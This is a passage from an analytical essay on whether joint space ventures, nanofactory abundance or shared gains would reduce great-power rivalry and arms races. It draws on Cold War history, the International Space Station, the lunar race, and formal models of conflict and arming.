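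Kennedy's staff had done little to prepare for the proposal. Arthur Schlesinger, who drafted the passage, later admitted that he had included it on speculation, forgetting that Kennedy had already tried the idea in Vienna. Two days before the speech, Kennedy asked James Webb, the head of NASA, whether Webb could stop people in the agency from undercutting him. Robert Gilruth, a senior NASA engineer, had just said in public that he trembled at the thought of fitting American and Soviet equipment together.

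The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, called the speech "very good" on the day it was given, according to *Russ praise president's U.N. speech* (Smith, 1963), a report for the news agency UPI. But the Soviet government made no official comment, and a Soviet weekly treated the offer as a propaganda stunt. Khrushchev's son Sergei, an engineer, recalled that his father warmed to the idea in private because it would save money and protect Soviet prestige. The Strategic Rocket Forces, which controlled the country's missiles, firmly opposed it.

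The Soviets had a reason to be wary of a joint programme, and it applies to many joint ventures in military technology. Alton Frye, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, pointed out in early 1964 that Soviet experts could learn much about American rockets from advertisements and technical reports in the trade press, whereas the Americans knew very little about Soviet ones. A joint programme would have required the Soviet side to reveal what its rockets could do and, more awkwardly, what they could not. Such openness can reassure a rival, but it can also reveal that the rival is ahead.

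Kennedy's offer also met resistance in Congress. Olin Teague, who chaired the House subcommittee on manned space flight, told his staff that he would as soon cooperate with a rattlesnake. The subcommittee that funded NASA came within one vote of cutting the agency's budget to $4.2 billion from the $5.7 billion Kennedy had requested. Many members had voted for Apollo to beat the Soviet Union and saw less reason to pay for it if the two countries went together. Three days after the speech, Kennedy assured the funding subcommittee's chairman that the offer was one more reason to press on with Apollo. In December, after Kennedy's death, Congress barred NASA from spending money on a joint manned landing with another country without congressional consent, and it renewed the ban for several years.

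President Johnson renewed the offer that month without success. In August 1964 the Soviet government gave its own Moon landing programme high priority, and in October Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from power. Nobody can say how a joint landing would have affected the arms race, since none took place. But the test ban came first, and the offer grew out of the better mood that followed it.

In the same speech, Kennedy accepted a Soviet proposal to negotiate a ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. The General Assembly endorsed such a ban within a month, and it became part of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. The superpowers found it easier to agree on a restriction than on a joint project, partly because neither had much use for bombs in orbit. Missiles on the ground were cheaper and more accurate.

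The United States and the Soviet Union also cooperated in more modest ways, agreeing in 1962 to share data from weather satellites and on space medicine. *US-Soviet Cooperation in Outer Space, Part 1* (National Security Archive, 2021) shows that NASA's Hugh Dryden and the Soviet academician Anatoly Blagonravov extended these exchanges in 1964. Each country shared its measurements but not its rockets, so the exchanges survived a good deal of hostility, though they did little to reduce it.

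### A handshake in orbit

In July 1975, on the first joint mission, an American Apollo capsule docked with a Soviet Soyuz, and the two commanders, Thomas Stafford and Alexei Leonov, shook hands in the hatchway. Engineers from the two countries had worked together for three years to make the docking possible. Stafford and Leonov stayed friends for life, and Stafford spoke at Leonov's funeral in 2019. Sherif had seen a similar effect in his experiments, where rival groups of boys became friendlier after working toward shared goals.

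*U.S.-Soviet Handshakes in Space and the Cold War Imaginary* (Jenks, 2021) treats the project as a catalyst for détente, the easing of tension between the superpowers in the 1970s. It may have helped in a small way. To prepare for the flight, Soviet officials had to show American visitors places they had long kept secret, and the planning brought officials from both sides into regular contact. But détente was already under way. President Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, signed the agreement on the flight in Moscow in May 1972, the same week that Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the first treaties limiting strategic weapons. By then the Americans had also won the race to the Moon, which made it easier for them to be generous. Nixon told a Soviet scientist afterwards, "It doesn't matter who is first because we will share the results".

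The handshake did not preserve détente either. Within months the superpowers were backing opposite sides in Angola's civil war. In 1976 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, the best known of the missiles that Reagan and Gorbachev later agreed to destroy. In December 1979 it invaded Afghanistan.

Cooperation in space had begun to flag even before the flight. A White House memorandum of 1974 describes the Soviet side as slow to discuss a second mission, and NASA as doubtful that another one with the same spacecraft would be worth much. Some exchanges among scientists did continue unaffected as relations worsened in the late 1970s and 1980s, but the National Security Archive is too generous in calling space cooperation "seemingly untouched." The United States let the main agreement on space lapse in 1982 to protest against martial law in Poland. The two countries signed a new one in 1987,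 and the Archive's *US-Soviet Cooperation in Outer Space, Part 2* (2021) credits the summits between Reagan and Gorbachev with boosting the joint work. On the whole, space cooperation followed changes in political relations.

### The Space Station and the war in Ukraine

The International Space Station is a harder case because the partnership is much deeper. The United States invited Russia to join in 1993, two years after the Soviet Union collapsed. The Americans wanted Russian experience, and wanted Russian rocket engineers to have work at home so that they would not sell their skills abroad. At about the same time, Russia agreed to respect international limits on missile exports and to cut back a sale of rocket technology to India. This is about as close as any space project has come to using a shared venture to secure restraint. But the restraint was only partial. Russian firms kept helping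 Iran's missile programme, and Congress responded in 2000 by restricting NASA's payments to Russia.

The first part of the International Space Station reached orbit in 1998, and crews have lived there since 2000. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives it as an example of rivals pooling resources for something too expensive to do alone. Pooling made Russia and the United States depend on each other. The station relied mainly on Russian engines to stay in orbit and on American solar panels for power. From 2011 to 2020, NASA had to buy seats on Russian spacecraft to send astronauts there.

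Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, in the middle of that period. In November 2021 it blew up one of its own satellites in a weapons test, and the station's crew, including two Russians, had to shelter from the debris. In February 2022 it launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The head of the Russian space agency warned that without Russian engines the station might fall on the United States or Europe. Yet the partnership continued, with the two agencies beginning a new exchange of seats in autumn 2022 and Russia agreeing in 2023 to stay until 2028.

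The International Space Station has been remarkably durable because neither the United States nor Russia could easily run it alone, but this dependence also kept it from restraining either of them. The United States could not expel Russia over Ukraine without risking its own laboratory, and Russia knew this. A joint venture can discourage aggression only if the aggressor expects to lose it. Because both governments worked hard to protect the station from their quarrels, a Russian leader deciding whether to invade had little reason to consider it.

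The station may have kept a channel of communication open between the countries, and some engineers in each surely think better of the other because of it. According to the earlier account of the summer camps, this kind of goodwill was the easy part to achieve.

### The new race to the Moon

China has never been a partner in the International Space Station. Since 2011 Congress has barred NASA from spending money on direct cooperation with the Chinese government or Chinese companies, unless Congress authorises it or NASA certifies, after consulting the FBI, that no sensitive technology will leak. The rule, known as the Wolf Amendment, closely resembles the ban of 1963. Its defenders argue, correctly, that China's space programme is hard to separate from its military. But the law has not held China back much. China now has its own station, Tiangong, and in 2024 it brought back the first samples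 from the far side of the Moon.

The United States and China are both heading for the Moon's south pole, where permanently shadowed craters hold water ice. People at a base there could drink the water, breathe oxygen extracted from it or turn it into rocket fuel. China plans a permanent settlement by 2040, and members of Congress have declared a new space race, according to CNN's *This year could mark a space-race tipping point* (2026). In November 2026 Chinese officials set out four steps to a crewed landing before 2030. The United States aims to land in 2028, which NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, calls "extraordinarily difficult". Nautilus' *The U.S.‑China Moon Race Has Reached a Critical Stage* (2026) finds no clear leader but considers the American date more likely to slip, because the plan depends on two companies' landers that have never touched down anywhere, and on refuelling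 one of them in orbit.

The language of the Moon contest between the United States and China is that of the 1960s. At a press conference in October, Isaacman pointed out that China first put a person in orbit in 2003, more than forty years after the Americans, who by then had landed on the Moon six times (Exame's *Nasa provoca China em disputa pela Lua* (2026)). The contest does not seem to be absorbing the two countries' rivalry, since by American estimates China's stock of nuclear warheads grew from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024.

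The rules for the Moon partly resemble those for Antarctica. The Outer Space Treaty forbids any state to claim territory or build military bases on the Moon. But the lunar poles have few sites with enough sunlight, nearby ice and level ground, and a base on one of them would in practice keep others off, even though no state could own the site. Gubrud expected disputes of this sort over any resources that new machines bring within reach. The treaty's right to visit another country's base depends on reciprocity and advance notice, which makes it weaker than the right to inspect in Antarctica.

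Two groups of countries are also writing their own rules. The United States leads the Artemis Accords, non-binding principles that 76 countries have signed. They allow temporary "safety zones" around each country's operations. China has not signed and is building an International Lunar Research Station with Russia and other partners. Whoever lands first will have a good deal of influence over how far a safety zone extends and what others may do near it, which gives even a government that doesn't care about prestige a reason to want to be first.

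There is still some hope for shared rules on the Moon. The twelve countries in Antarctica settled their differences before anyone had found anything worth mining there, and nobody yet knows whether the Moon's ice is worth extracting. A government that is unsure whether it will win might accept shared rules more readily now than after one side has built a base. But rules that bind only one contestant's partners would repeat the mistake Spain and Portugal made at Tordesillas, when they divided the world without including the other powers.

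### Deudney's case against expansion

The political scientist Daniel Deudney thinks the hope that space exploration will replace rivalry is both mistaken and dangerous. "Dark Skies" (2020) argues that expansion into space has already made war more dangerous and would eventually threaten human survival. Space enthusiasts usually leave ballistic missiles out of their histories, but Deudney includes them because a long-range missile travels through space on its way to its target. If missiles are included, the largest effect of the space age so far has been to let two countries destroy each other in half an hour.

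Milligan (2024), in *Is Space Expansion the Road to Dystopia?*, picks out four dangers in Deudney's argument about the future. Weapons in orbit would make nuclear war on Earth more likely. Building and protecting extensive machinery in space could push the world towards a single authoritarian government. People who learned to steer asteroids away from the Earth could also steer them towards it. A colony on Mars might in time become an enemy with little fellow feeling for people on Earth. Deudney concludes that humanity should put off ambitious expansion for at least several centuries. In the meantime, he would keep satellites that monitor the climate or verify disarmament, and would use the space programme to help get rid of nuclear weapons.

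Al Globus, of the National Space Society, replied to Deudney in *Not so dark skies*, published in The Space Review. His strongest argument is that asteroids would make poor weapons. The Earth moves its own width in about seven minutes, so an asteroid on course to hit it will miss if it is made to arrive a few minutes early or late. An attacker would have to nudge an enormous object years ahead and have it arrive within those few minutes. A state with nuclear warheads, which are quicker, more accurate and easier to hide, would have little reason to try. Globus also objects that Deudney never quantifies the dangers he describes or compares them with the dangers of staying on Earth. If everyone lives on one planet, a large enough war or impact could kill them all, while settlements elsewhere could survive and send people back.

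Globus is persuasive about the asteroids, at least for the next century or so. But the refuge he describes might help the species outlive a war without making one any less likely. He expects the sight of the Earth from space to reduce the chance of nuclear war only "a bit", and thinks it is impossible to say whether settlement would lead to more war or less.

Globus also rejects the charge about missiles. He compares it to blaming the car industry for tanks, and says that the American space programme soon stopped depending on military rockets and contributed little to them. He is partly right, because governments wanted missiles before they wanted astronauts, and would have built them even if nobody had wanted to go to the Moon. This is a good defence of space exploration, but it is awkward for people who hope that exploration will replace an arms race, because the more separate the two programmes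 are, the less reason there is to expect one to draw anything away from the other.

Other critics doubt Deudney's solution more than his account of the dangers. *Dark Skies*, a 2023 post on the blog Bayesian Investor, finds little support in Deudney's book for his belief that restraint would turn out better. Milligan accepts that some of the dangers are real but sees no way to get governments to give up their ambitions, just as they have not given up nuclear weapons. He also thinks the worst period might be short, because a country able to aim an asteroid could also help deflect one.

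Deudney makes a more modest proposal, that no single government or company should be able to redirect an asteroid by itself. Milligan thinks this is sensible. It would be an unusual joint venture in space, because everyone would gain from the protection, and a country that tried to build the system alone would break the arrangement that kept the others from building theirs. Apollo-Soyuz and the Space Station required less of their participants.

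## Would nanofactories that meet local needs make conflict pointless?

Nanofactories could meet local needs without requiring rivals to work together, as even a joint defence against asteroids would. But this abundance could make fighting pointless only if states fight mainly over things that a factory can make.

### The case for plenty

A country that could arrange atoms cheaply would have little need for rare ones. Drexler's *Engines Of Creation* (1986) begins with pairs such as coal and diamonds, which both consist of carbon, and argues that the arrangement of atoms makes one cheap and the other precious. The Space Review's *The coming era of atomically precise manufacturing and its implications for space* names carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and hydrogen as substitutes for rarer materials such as copper. Air and water contain all four, so no country could corner the supply.

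The case for nanofactories also relies on cheap energy. A summary of Drexler's *Radical Abundance* (2013) describes solar arrays that cost no more than cardboard and aluminium foil, which would let a country without oil run its own factories. The Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing vs. Peak Oil* (2004) claimed that if oil production peaked as early as 2008, only factories able to copy themselves could replace the world's oil infrastructure without severe economic pain. Production did not peak then, and solar panels became very cheap in the 2010s without nanofactories.

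Since nanofactories could also copy themselves, poor countries might be able to lift themselves out of poverty, as Phoenix and Treder (2008) suggest in *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk*. No government would then have to conquer its neighbours or win their favour to get machinery, fuel or ore.

The Pacific war offers this argument some support. In July 1941 the United States responded to Japan's occupation of southern Indochina by freezing Japanese assets, which soon stopped the oil sales that provided most of Japan's supply. Japan's leaders decided to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies, and attacked Pearl Harbor partly to protect that advance. They would not have needed those oilfields if they could have made fuel from air and sunlight. But the embargo came after four years of war in China, which Japan had begun out of imperial ambition as well as a need for raw materials.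 With its own fuel, Japan might have gone on conquering, since no embargo could have threatened its navy.

In the Foresight Institute's story of a secret assembler race, from the 1991 book "Unbounding the Future", investment in molecular manufacturing soars because it promises to free Japan from dependence on foreign trade, food, raw materials and politics. None of the great powers in the story is particularly hostile. But strategists everywhere realize that a country with better technology could safely disarm all the others, so they plan for what their rivals could do, whatever those rivals intend.

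Nanofactory goods might also cost more than enthusiasts suggest. Phoenix and Treder cite a preliminary estimate that a primitive nanofactory would use about 200 kilowatt-hours to make a kilogram of product. They compare this with refining aluminium, although a smelter uses only about 15 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity to make a 1,500-kilogram car would cost $30,000, about the price of a modest new car today. Phoenix and Treder expect stronger materials to make products lighter, and nanofactories could build their own solar collectors, so the cost might fall a lot. The Foresight Institute's *The Spiral of Capability* predicts that energy and materials will be a significant cost but not an enormous one.

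Local production would not make countries fully independent either. In *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*, the economist Robin Hanson considers a world in which small plants in or near people's homes make most goods. Customers would still pay for energy, inputs, waste disposal and product design. Companies that owned the technical standards would hold a commanding position, as Intel and Microsoft did with personal computers. A country that stopped importing steel and oil could therefore come to depend on foreign software.

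### What trade protects

A government that relies on goods from its neighbours has a reason not to bomb them. Treder argued in a piece for the IEET that self-sufficiency would remove this reason. He and Phoenix later added that trade in designs would be a poor substitute for trade in goods, because designs are easy to copy and countries might quarrel over theft.

Phoenix and Treder also expect attackers to lose less by going to war. Today a country may profit more from trading with an intact neighbour than from owning a ruined one. If nanofactories could rebuild cities quickly, the destruction would matter less to the winner. Remote-controlled robots weighing from a few grams to many tons could occupy territory without risking the attacker's soldiers. They doubt that using robots would spare civilians, since the machines would make it easier to fight where people live.

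Abundance would therefore lower both the gains and the costs of conquest. Suppose a government values a neighbour's resources at 8 and control over its policies at 2, while a war would cost 15. It stays at peace because the war would cost more than it could gain. Now suppose that nanofactories make the resources worthless to it and cut the cost of war to 1. War becomes worthwhile, even though the possible gain has fallen from 10 to 2. These numbers are invented and apply only if the attacker wins, and a neighbour with its own robots could make the war far more costly. But if the cost of war fell faster than the gains, abundance would make war more likely.

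Scholars disagree about how well trade keeps the peace. The political scientist Dale Copeland, in "Economic Interdependence and War" (2015), argues that dependence restrains a state that expects trade to continue, but can push a state towards war if it expects its rivals to cut it off, as it did Japan in 1941. On this view, nanofactories would remove a restraint on war when relations were good and a motive for it when they were bad. They would also make economic sanctions useless against a country that imported nothing.

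### Does conquest pay?

People hoped that economics would make war pointless long before anyone thought of nanofactories. In "The Great Illusion" (1910), the journalist Norman Angell argued that conquest no longer made a country richer, because modern wealth lay in credit, contracts and skilled work. A looting army would destroy these and damage the banks at home. If the conqueror respected property, the inhabitants would keep their wealth and the conqueror's citizens would be no richer. Angell pointed out that investors paid more for the bonds of weak states such as Belgium and Norway than for comparable German or Russian ones, so a large army did not seem to make wealth safer.

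Four years later Germany invaded Belgium, which brought it into war with Britain, its best customer. The invasion is weaker evidence against Angell than people often suppose, because he had called war futile, not impossible, and the First World War impoverished most of the countries that fought it. But the German army wanted Belgium as a route into France and cared little about its wealth. Many historians also think Germany's leaders accepted the risk of war in 1914 because they expected Russia to be much stronger within a few years. Even if every government had accepted Angell's economics, those that feared for their security would still have had a reason to fight.

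Angell was also only partly right about the economics. The political scientist Peter Liberman found in "Does Conquest Pay?" (1996) that a ruthless occupier could extract a great deal from an industrial country, as Nazi Germany did from France. Nanofactories would make Angell's claim truer than in his day, because an army would gain little by seizing factories that its own country could copy overnight.

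The political scientist Erik Gartzke tested a related idea in "The Capitalist Peace" (2007), using records of military disputes between pairs of countries. He reasoned that rich countries have less use for each other's land but still care about each other's policies, and can afford to send forces a long way to change them. He found that economic development was associated with fewer disputes between neighbours, who are the most likely to fight over land, but not between countries further apart. NATO's bombing of Serbia in 1999 was a conflict over policy in Gartzke's sense, since NATO's members all wanted Serbia to stop its campaign against the Albanians of Kosovo and none wanted Serbian land.

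Gartzke also found fewer disputes between countries with open financial markets. Nanofactories would probably make countries richer but leave them with fewer financial ties, so his findings give reasons to expect both less conflict and more. The rich countries in his data had mostly grown rich through trade and investment, which makes it hard to tell whether wealth without trade would have made them as peaceful.

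### Cheap arsenals and the question of a lead

Gubrud argued in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) that other countries don't try to match American military spending mainly because of the cost. Once self-replicating machines could build weapons, states could keep doubling their arsenals while spending very little. A government that held back would keep its forces far below what it could easily afford, and Gubrud doubted that such restraint would last.

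Gubrud also expected abundance to create new things to fight over. The same machines would let countries mine and build in the oceans, in Antarctica and in space. These places would become worth claiming just as declining trade weakened the common interest in a stable world and people who had lost their jobs wondered what they had to look forward to. Some governments would want to divide the new territory fairly, while others would take whatever they reached first. He thought this issue was the most likely to set even friendly democracies against each other. The Antarctic Treaty would certainly be harder to keep if mining in Antarctica became cheap.

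Gubrud doubted that any country would gain a decisive lead. The earlier a country tried to build the machines, the more it would have to spend, so even an enormous effort would gain it a lead of a few years at most. Its rivals would be catching up at lower cost. They would also have nuclear weapons, and Gubrud did not think politicians would dare attack a large nuclear arsenal.

Phoenix and Treder reply that the outcome is less clear. They think a lead of even a few months could be decisive if factories multiply exponentially and a country has its designs ready. They also warn that if everybody expected the first country to strike at once, a country that finished its machines without being attacked would know it was first, and would have every reason to strike before others caught up.

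Gubrud's own figures suggest that the two sides disagree less than they seem to. He supposed that the machines might copy themselves in as little as fifteen minutes, so even an hour's delay would leave a country far behind at first. But growth that fast would use up the available materials and energy within hours or days. A rival that started two months late could then reach its own limit just as quickly, if the leader allowed it to. Whether a short lead is decisive therefore depends largely on whether the leader would use the time to attack, which can't be predicted from calculations about the machines.

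Hanson notes that the size of the first country's advantage would also depend on how much manufacturing cost just beforehand. If ordinary automated factories had already become cheap and flexible, the first self-copying factory would make less difference. Phoenix and Treder similarly say that other technologies would have matched many of the strengths of molecular manufacturing by 2040 or 2050. They considered such a long delay implausible and thought that a well-funded programme might succeed before 2020. That date has passed, so a late and less dramatic arrival now seems more plausible than when they wrote.

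Even if Gubrud is right about the lead, the race would not be safe. He thought the most compelling reason to expect an arms race was rivals' fear that somebody might get far ahead. Phoenix and Treder sensibly warn that if governments accept their argument that such a race is unstable, and the argument turns out to be wrong, governments may attack each other for no reason.

### A more hopeful assessment

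Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, reached a more favourable view by considering the effects of molecular manufacturing on six areas of life, together with a catch-all category for anything they had missed. They did not try to put numbers on the effects, which they thought too complex and ambiguous to quantify. Their judgements were as follows:

| Area | Expected effect | Main reasons |
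|---|---|---|
| Material wealth | Modest benefit | Extra goods do less for people who already have many |
| Environment | Very large benefit | Cheap solar power, and machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air |
| Military affairs | Tentatively beneficial | Help with nuclear disarmament may outweigh violence by terrorists and rogue states |
| Surveillance | Unclear | Governments could detect threats more easily, but also oppress people more easily |
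| Artificial intelligence | Harmful | Faster computers could leave people less time to make advanced AI safe |
| Space | Beneficial | Cheaper and lighter materials for spacecraft |

Umbrello and Baum's judgement on military affairs is their most direct conflict with Gubrud. They observe that most states now want accurate weapons that do limited damage, but these are expensive. If nanofactories made them cheap, countries could deter attacks without nuclear weapons, and the United States and Russia might agree to disarm. They also deny that arms races are inevitable. Only ten of about 200 countries have ever built nuclear weapons, and only two of those ran an open-ended race.

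This is a useful reply to the assumption that every new weapon starts a race. But nuclear weapons require rare materials and large plants that are hard to hide, which helps explain why so few countries have them. Phoenix and Treder think a starter nanofactory, by contrast, would be easier to smuggle than a stick of gum. Recent events don't support the argument about disarmament either. Russia and Ukraine now build millions of cheap drones a year, yet the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces expired in February 2026. This is only a rough test, since drones can't do everything long-range missiles can.

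Umbrello and Baum acknowledge that their method leaves out connections between the areas. This is a serious omission for the question of war, because making everything at home might make a country both richer and, with less trade to lose, more willing to fight. They do not consider this in their discussion of military affairs. They reach no firm conclusion about the overall effect, but they conclude that any research should be accompanied by effective governance.

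### Atoms for Peace

Governments have offered the world abundance once before from a technology that could also make weapons. On 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and other fissile materials to an international agency, which would use them for medicine, farming and electricity generation. He hoped the plan would bring power to countries short of it and reduce the stockpiles available for bombs. Lewis Strauss, head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted in 1954 that the next generation would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter".

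The programme, called Atoms for Peace, did a good deal for medicine and research. It also led to the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, whose inspectors still check that countries use their civilian nuclear materials peacefully. But nuclear electricity never became that cheap, and the contributions of material were far too small to slow the arms race. The American arsenal grew from about 1,200 warheads in 1953 to more than 18,000 in 1960.

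Atoms for Peace also made it easier for other countries to build bombs. Canada supplied India with a research reactor, and the United States provided heavy water for it, after India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes. India used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear test, in 1974, which it described as a peaceful explosion.

In "Spreading Temptation" (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation and found that countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme later, especially if they faced military threats. The help gave them trained people and equipment, which made a bomb look easier to get. Some of these governments may have sought the help because they already wanted a bomb, so the agreements were probably not the whole cause.

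In "Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation" (2017), Nicholas Miller, another political scientist, found that countries with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, contrary to the usual fear. Such programmes make a bomb easier to build, but they also attract scrutiny and give the country more to lose from sanctions, for example if foreign suppliers cut off its fuel. This finding is much less reassuring about nanofactories, because a country that could make its own fuel, parts and machines would have little reason to fear a cutoff by suppliers.

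### What would stay scarce

Countries sometimes fight over places. India and Pakistan have kept soldiers on the Siachen Glacier since 1984, at heights where cold and avalanches have killed more of them than combat has. Nobody lives there, and neither country needs the ice. Nanofactories couldn't make a second Jerusalem, and whoever held a strait or mountain pass could still control movement through it, even if everyone on both sides were rich.

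Land would also keep some of its ordinary economic value, because solar power takes up space. In a sunny country, a square metre of panels produces about one kilowatt-hour a day. If nanofactories used 200 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of goods, making one tonne a year for each person would take about 550 square metres of panels per person. In Japan, those panels would cover nearly a fifth of the country. Better nanofactories might need much less energy, but large, sunny and thinly populated countries would still have an advantage.

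Useful orbits are limited too. A satellite stays above the same point on the ground only if it circles directly over the equator at a height of about 36,000 kilometres, and satellites too close together there can interfere with each other's signals. In 1976 Colombia, Indonesia and several other equatorial countries claimed the stretches of this orbit above their territory. Other governments rejected the claims, but cheap spaceflight would bring many more satellites and more such disputes.

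Governments also want control over people, whether to spread a religion or ideology, to protect a minority abroad or to rule a territory they regard as theirs. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced computer chips. If nanofactories could make such chips anywhere, other countries would have less reason to defend the island, but China's claim to it is older than the chip industry and would remain.

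Status and safety would also stay scarce, however much the factories produced. *Paretotopian goal alignment* (Drexler, 2024) argues that the prospect of far greater resources can reduce the incentive for conflict, even when dividing them is zero-sum. But formal models of arming suggest that abundance alone may not stop rivals from building weapons. A government that could produce an army in a week would have to plan for neighbours that could do the same, even if no country lacked food, fuel or metal.

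## Why might rivals still arm when there is enough for everyone?

Rivals with plenty might still arm to protect it or to take more. Economists long neglected this possibility because they usually assumed that people keep what they make. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2007) reports that Trygve Haavelmo modelled the choice between producing and grabbing in 1954, but few economists followed him until Jack Hirshleifer and Herschel Grossman took up the subject decades later. In the survey's central model, having more resources does not lead two rivals to put a smaller share of them into weapons.

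### A contest over everything both sides make

Each side has resources R. It turns an amount g into arms and uses the rest to make goods, with each unit of resources yielding A units of goods. No court or police force protects property, so all the goods go into one pool, and each side's share of the pool equals its share of the arms. Side 1 therefore receives

g₁/(g₁ + g₂) × A(2R − g₁ − g₂)

which simplifies to

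A × [2R × g₁/(g₁ + g₂) − g₁].

Inside the brackets, one more unit of arms uses up one unit of side 1's resources and brings it 2R × g₂/(g₁ + g₂)². Side 1 should keep arming until that gain falls to one unit. If both sides do this and arm equally, R/(2g) = 1, so g = R/2. Each side puts half its resources into arms and consumes half of what it would have consumed if neither had armed. Productivity, A, multiplies both the loss and the gain from arming, so it doesn't change these fractions.

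Suppose R is 100 and A is 1. If each side holds only 10 units of arms, each gets half of 180 units of goods, or 90. Side 1 could then double its arms and take two thirds of 170, about 113, so the low level doesn't last. When each side holds 50 units of arms, each gets 50 units of goods. Side 1 would get 49.1 if it raised its arms to 60, and 48.9 if it cut them to 40. If productivity rises a hundredfold, so do all these amounts of goods, and 50 units of arms is still the best choice. Both sides are much richer, but they hold as many arms as before and give up a hundred times as many goods to do so.

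The share of resources spent on arms rises with how decisive a military advantage is. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's model, each side's chance of winning depends on its arms raised to a power m, where a higher m leaves less to luck. A side with resources R then spends mR/(m + 1) on arms, which is half its resources when m is 1 and a fifth when m is a quarter. Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, found that a world without a ruler can last only if fighting is not too decisive and incomes stay above what people need to survive. A technology that let a small lead decide a war could therefore do more harm than a general rise in wealth could undo.

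One side might also reach plenty first. Suppose both sides have 100 units of resources, side 1 is four times as productive at making goods, and m equals 1. Side 2 gives up fewer goods for each weapon, so it makes 83 units of arms to side 1's 42. It ends up with two thirds of the goods, though it made very few of them. Garfinkel and Skaperdas use this result to explain why kings and knights lived better than the people who fed them. But the result assumes that the more productive side is no better at making weapons, which would probably be false of a country with advanced AI or nanofactories.

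The model's result also depends on its rule for dividing the goods. When only the ratio of arms matters, a side with one gun takes everything from a side with none, so two unarmed sides can never both stay unarmed. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* considers a rule based on the difference between the two sides' arms, which leaves an unarmed side some chance and makes unarmed peace possible. Side 1's share might be 1/(1 + e^(k(g₂ − g₁))), where k measures how much each extra unit of arms counts. With this rule in the model above, each side spends R − 1/k on arms, or nothing if R is below 1/k. If k is 0.01, two sides with 100 units of resources each will not arm at all, while two sides with 1,000 each will put 900 into weapons. Productivity in making goods still has no effect on arming, but having more resources that can become weapons greatly increases it.

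These are simple models, and real countries spend far less than half their resources on arms. American military spending fell from about 9 per cent of national output in 1968 to between 3 and 4 per cent in recent years, while the country grew much richer. Changing threats explain much of that fall, but a model in which all property can be seized clearly overstates arms spending. Garfinkel and Skaperdas also knew of no estimates of how arms translate into victories. The waste may still be large. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025) argue in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* that the costs of conflict considerably exceed standard estimates of the losses from other economic distortions.

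### When goods are hard to seize

A small extension makes the model less extreme. It is only an illustration, and does not come from the survey. Suppose each side can always keep a fraction s of its own output, so that the two contest only the rest. Side 1 now receives

A × [sR − g₁ + (1 − s) × 2R × g₁/(g₁ + g₂)]

and the same steps as before give g = R(1 − s)/2. With R at 100, the results are:

| Productivity | Share of output that is safe | Arms on each side | Goods for each side |
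|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 0% | 50 | 5,000 |
| 1 | 80% | 10 | 90 |
| 100 | 80% | 10 | 9,000 |

Multiplying productivity by a hundred does not change the share of resources spent on arms, but making four fifths of output safe from seizure cuts that share from half to a tenth. This suggests that abundance could reduce arming if it also made possessions safer. A technology that made goods so easy to copy that nobody bothered to steal them would make people richer and their possessions safer. The same technology might also produce weapons that could break through any defence, which would make possessions less safe.

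### Drexler's case for sharing

Drexler gives the best reply to this pessimism. He uses the word "Paretotopia" for futures in which all parties make very large gains. In 2018 he asked an audience to compare ordinary growth with a thousandfold expansion of resources. Suppose two powers each start with half of a total of 1. If the total grows to 1.5 and one power takes 90 per cent, the other falls from 0.5 to 0.15 and has a strong reason to resist. If the total grows to 1,000, a power left with only a tenth still has 200 times what it started with. The power that took the rest would have 1,800 times its original holding, compared with 1,000 times under equal shares, and would have risked a ruinous conflict for the difference.

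This argument assumes that people care less and less about additional goods as they get richer. Economists often measure satisfaction by the logarithm of wealth, so that doubling a person's wealth is worth the same to them however rich they are. By that measure, taking 90 per cent instead of half is worth as much after the expansion as before it, although it looks small beside the gain from the expansion itself. Drexler concedes in a note that this measure does not fit people's preferences well. He thinks most people would be much keener to go from $100,000 a year to $200,000 than from $100 million to $200 million.

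Suppose the satisfaction from x units of goods is x/(1 + x), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. Two sides can share a total equally or gamble on an even chance of everything or nothing. When the total is 2, sharing gives each side 0.50 and gambling gives 0.33 on average, an advantage of 0.17 for sharing. When the total is 1,000, sharing gives 0.998 and gambling gives 0.4995, an advantage of 0.50. But if satisfaction simply equals the amount of goods, sharing and gambling give the same average satisfaction at every total. Most citizens are probably closer to the first case, while a leader who wants endless territory or influence is closer to the second.

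The argument is also weak because much of a race consists of small decisions. Drexler says the argument requires leaders to face what amounts to a single decision about the whole expansion, and that a series of small decisions would be different. A small decision, such as whether to delay a test by a month, doesn't seem to put a thousandfold gain at risk on its own.

Drexler (2025), in *Coercive Cooperation*, assigns payoffs to the choice facing great powers with advanced AI. If both seek security through defence, each gets 95. If only one seeks domination, it gets 100 and the other gets −100. If both seek domination, each gets an uncertain result between those extremes. Drexler says that informed, rational states with confidence in each other would cooperate. On the payoffs alone, however, a state does slightly better by dominating a cooperative rival, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

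The temptation to dominate a cooperative rival is so small that a little risk removes it. If a failed attempt has a payoff of −100, cooperation is the better choice once attempts fail more than one time in forty. The game is then a trust dilemma, but cooperation still requires a lot of trust. Suppose attempts fail one time in ten, and mutual competition is an even gamble worth 0. A state should then cooperate only if it is at least about 87 per cent sure that its rival will, because wrongly trusting a rival has a payoff of −100. If defences raised that payoff to −10, 40 per cent would be enough.

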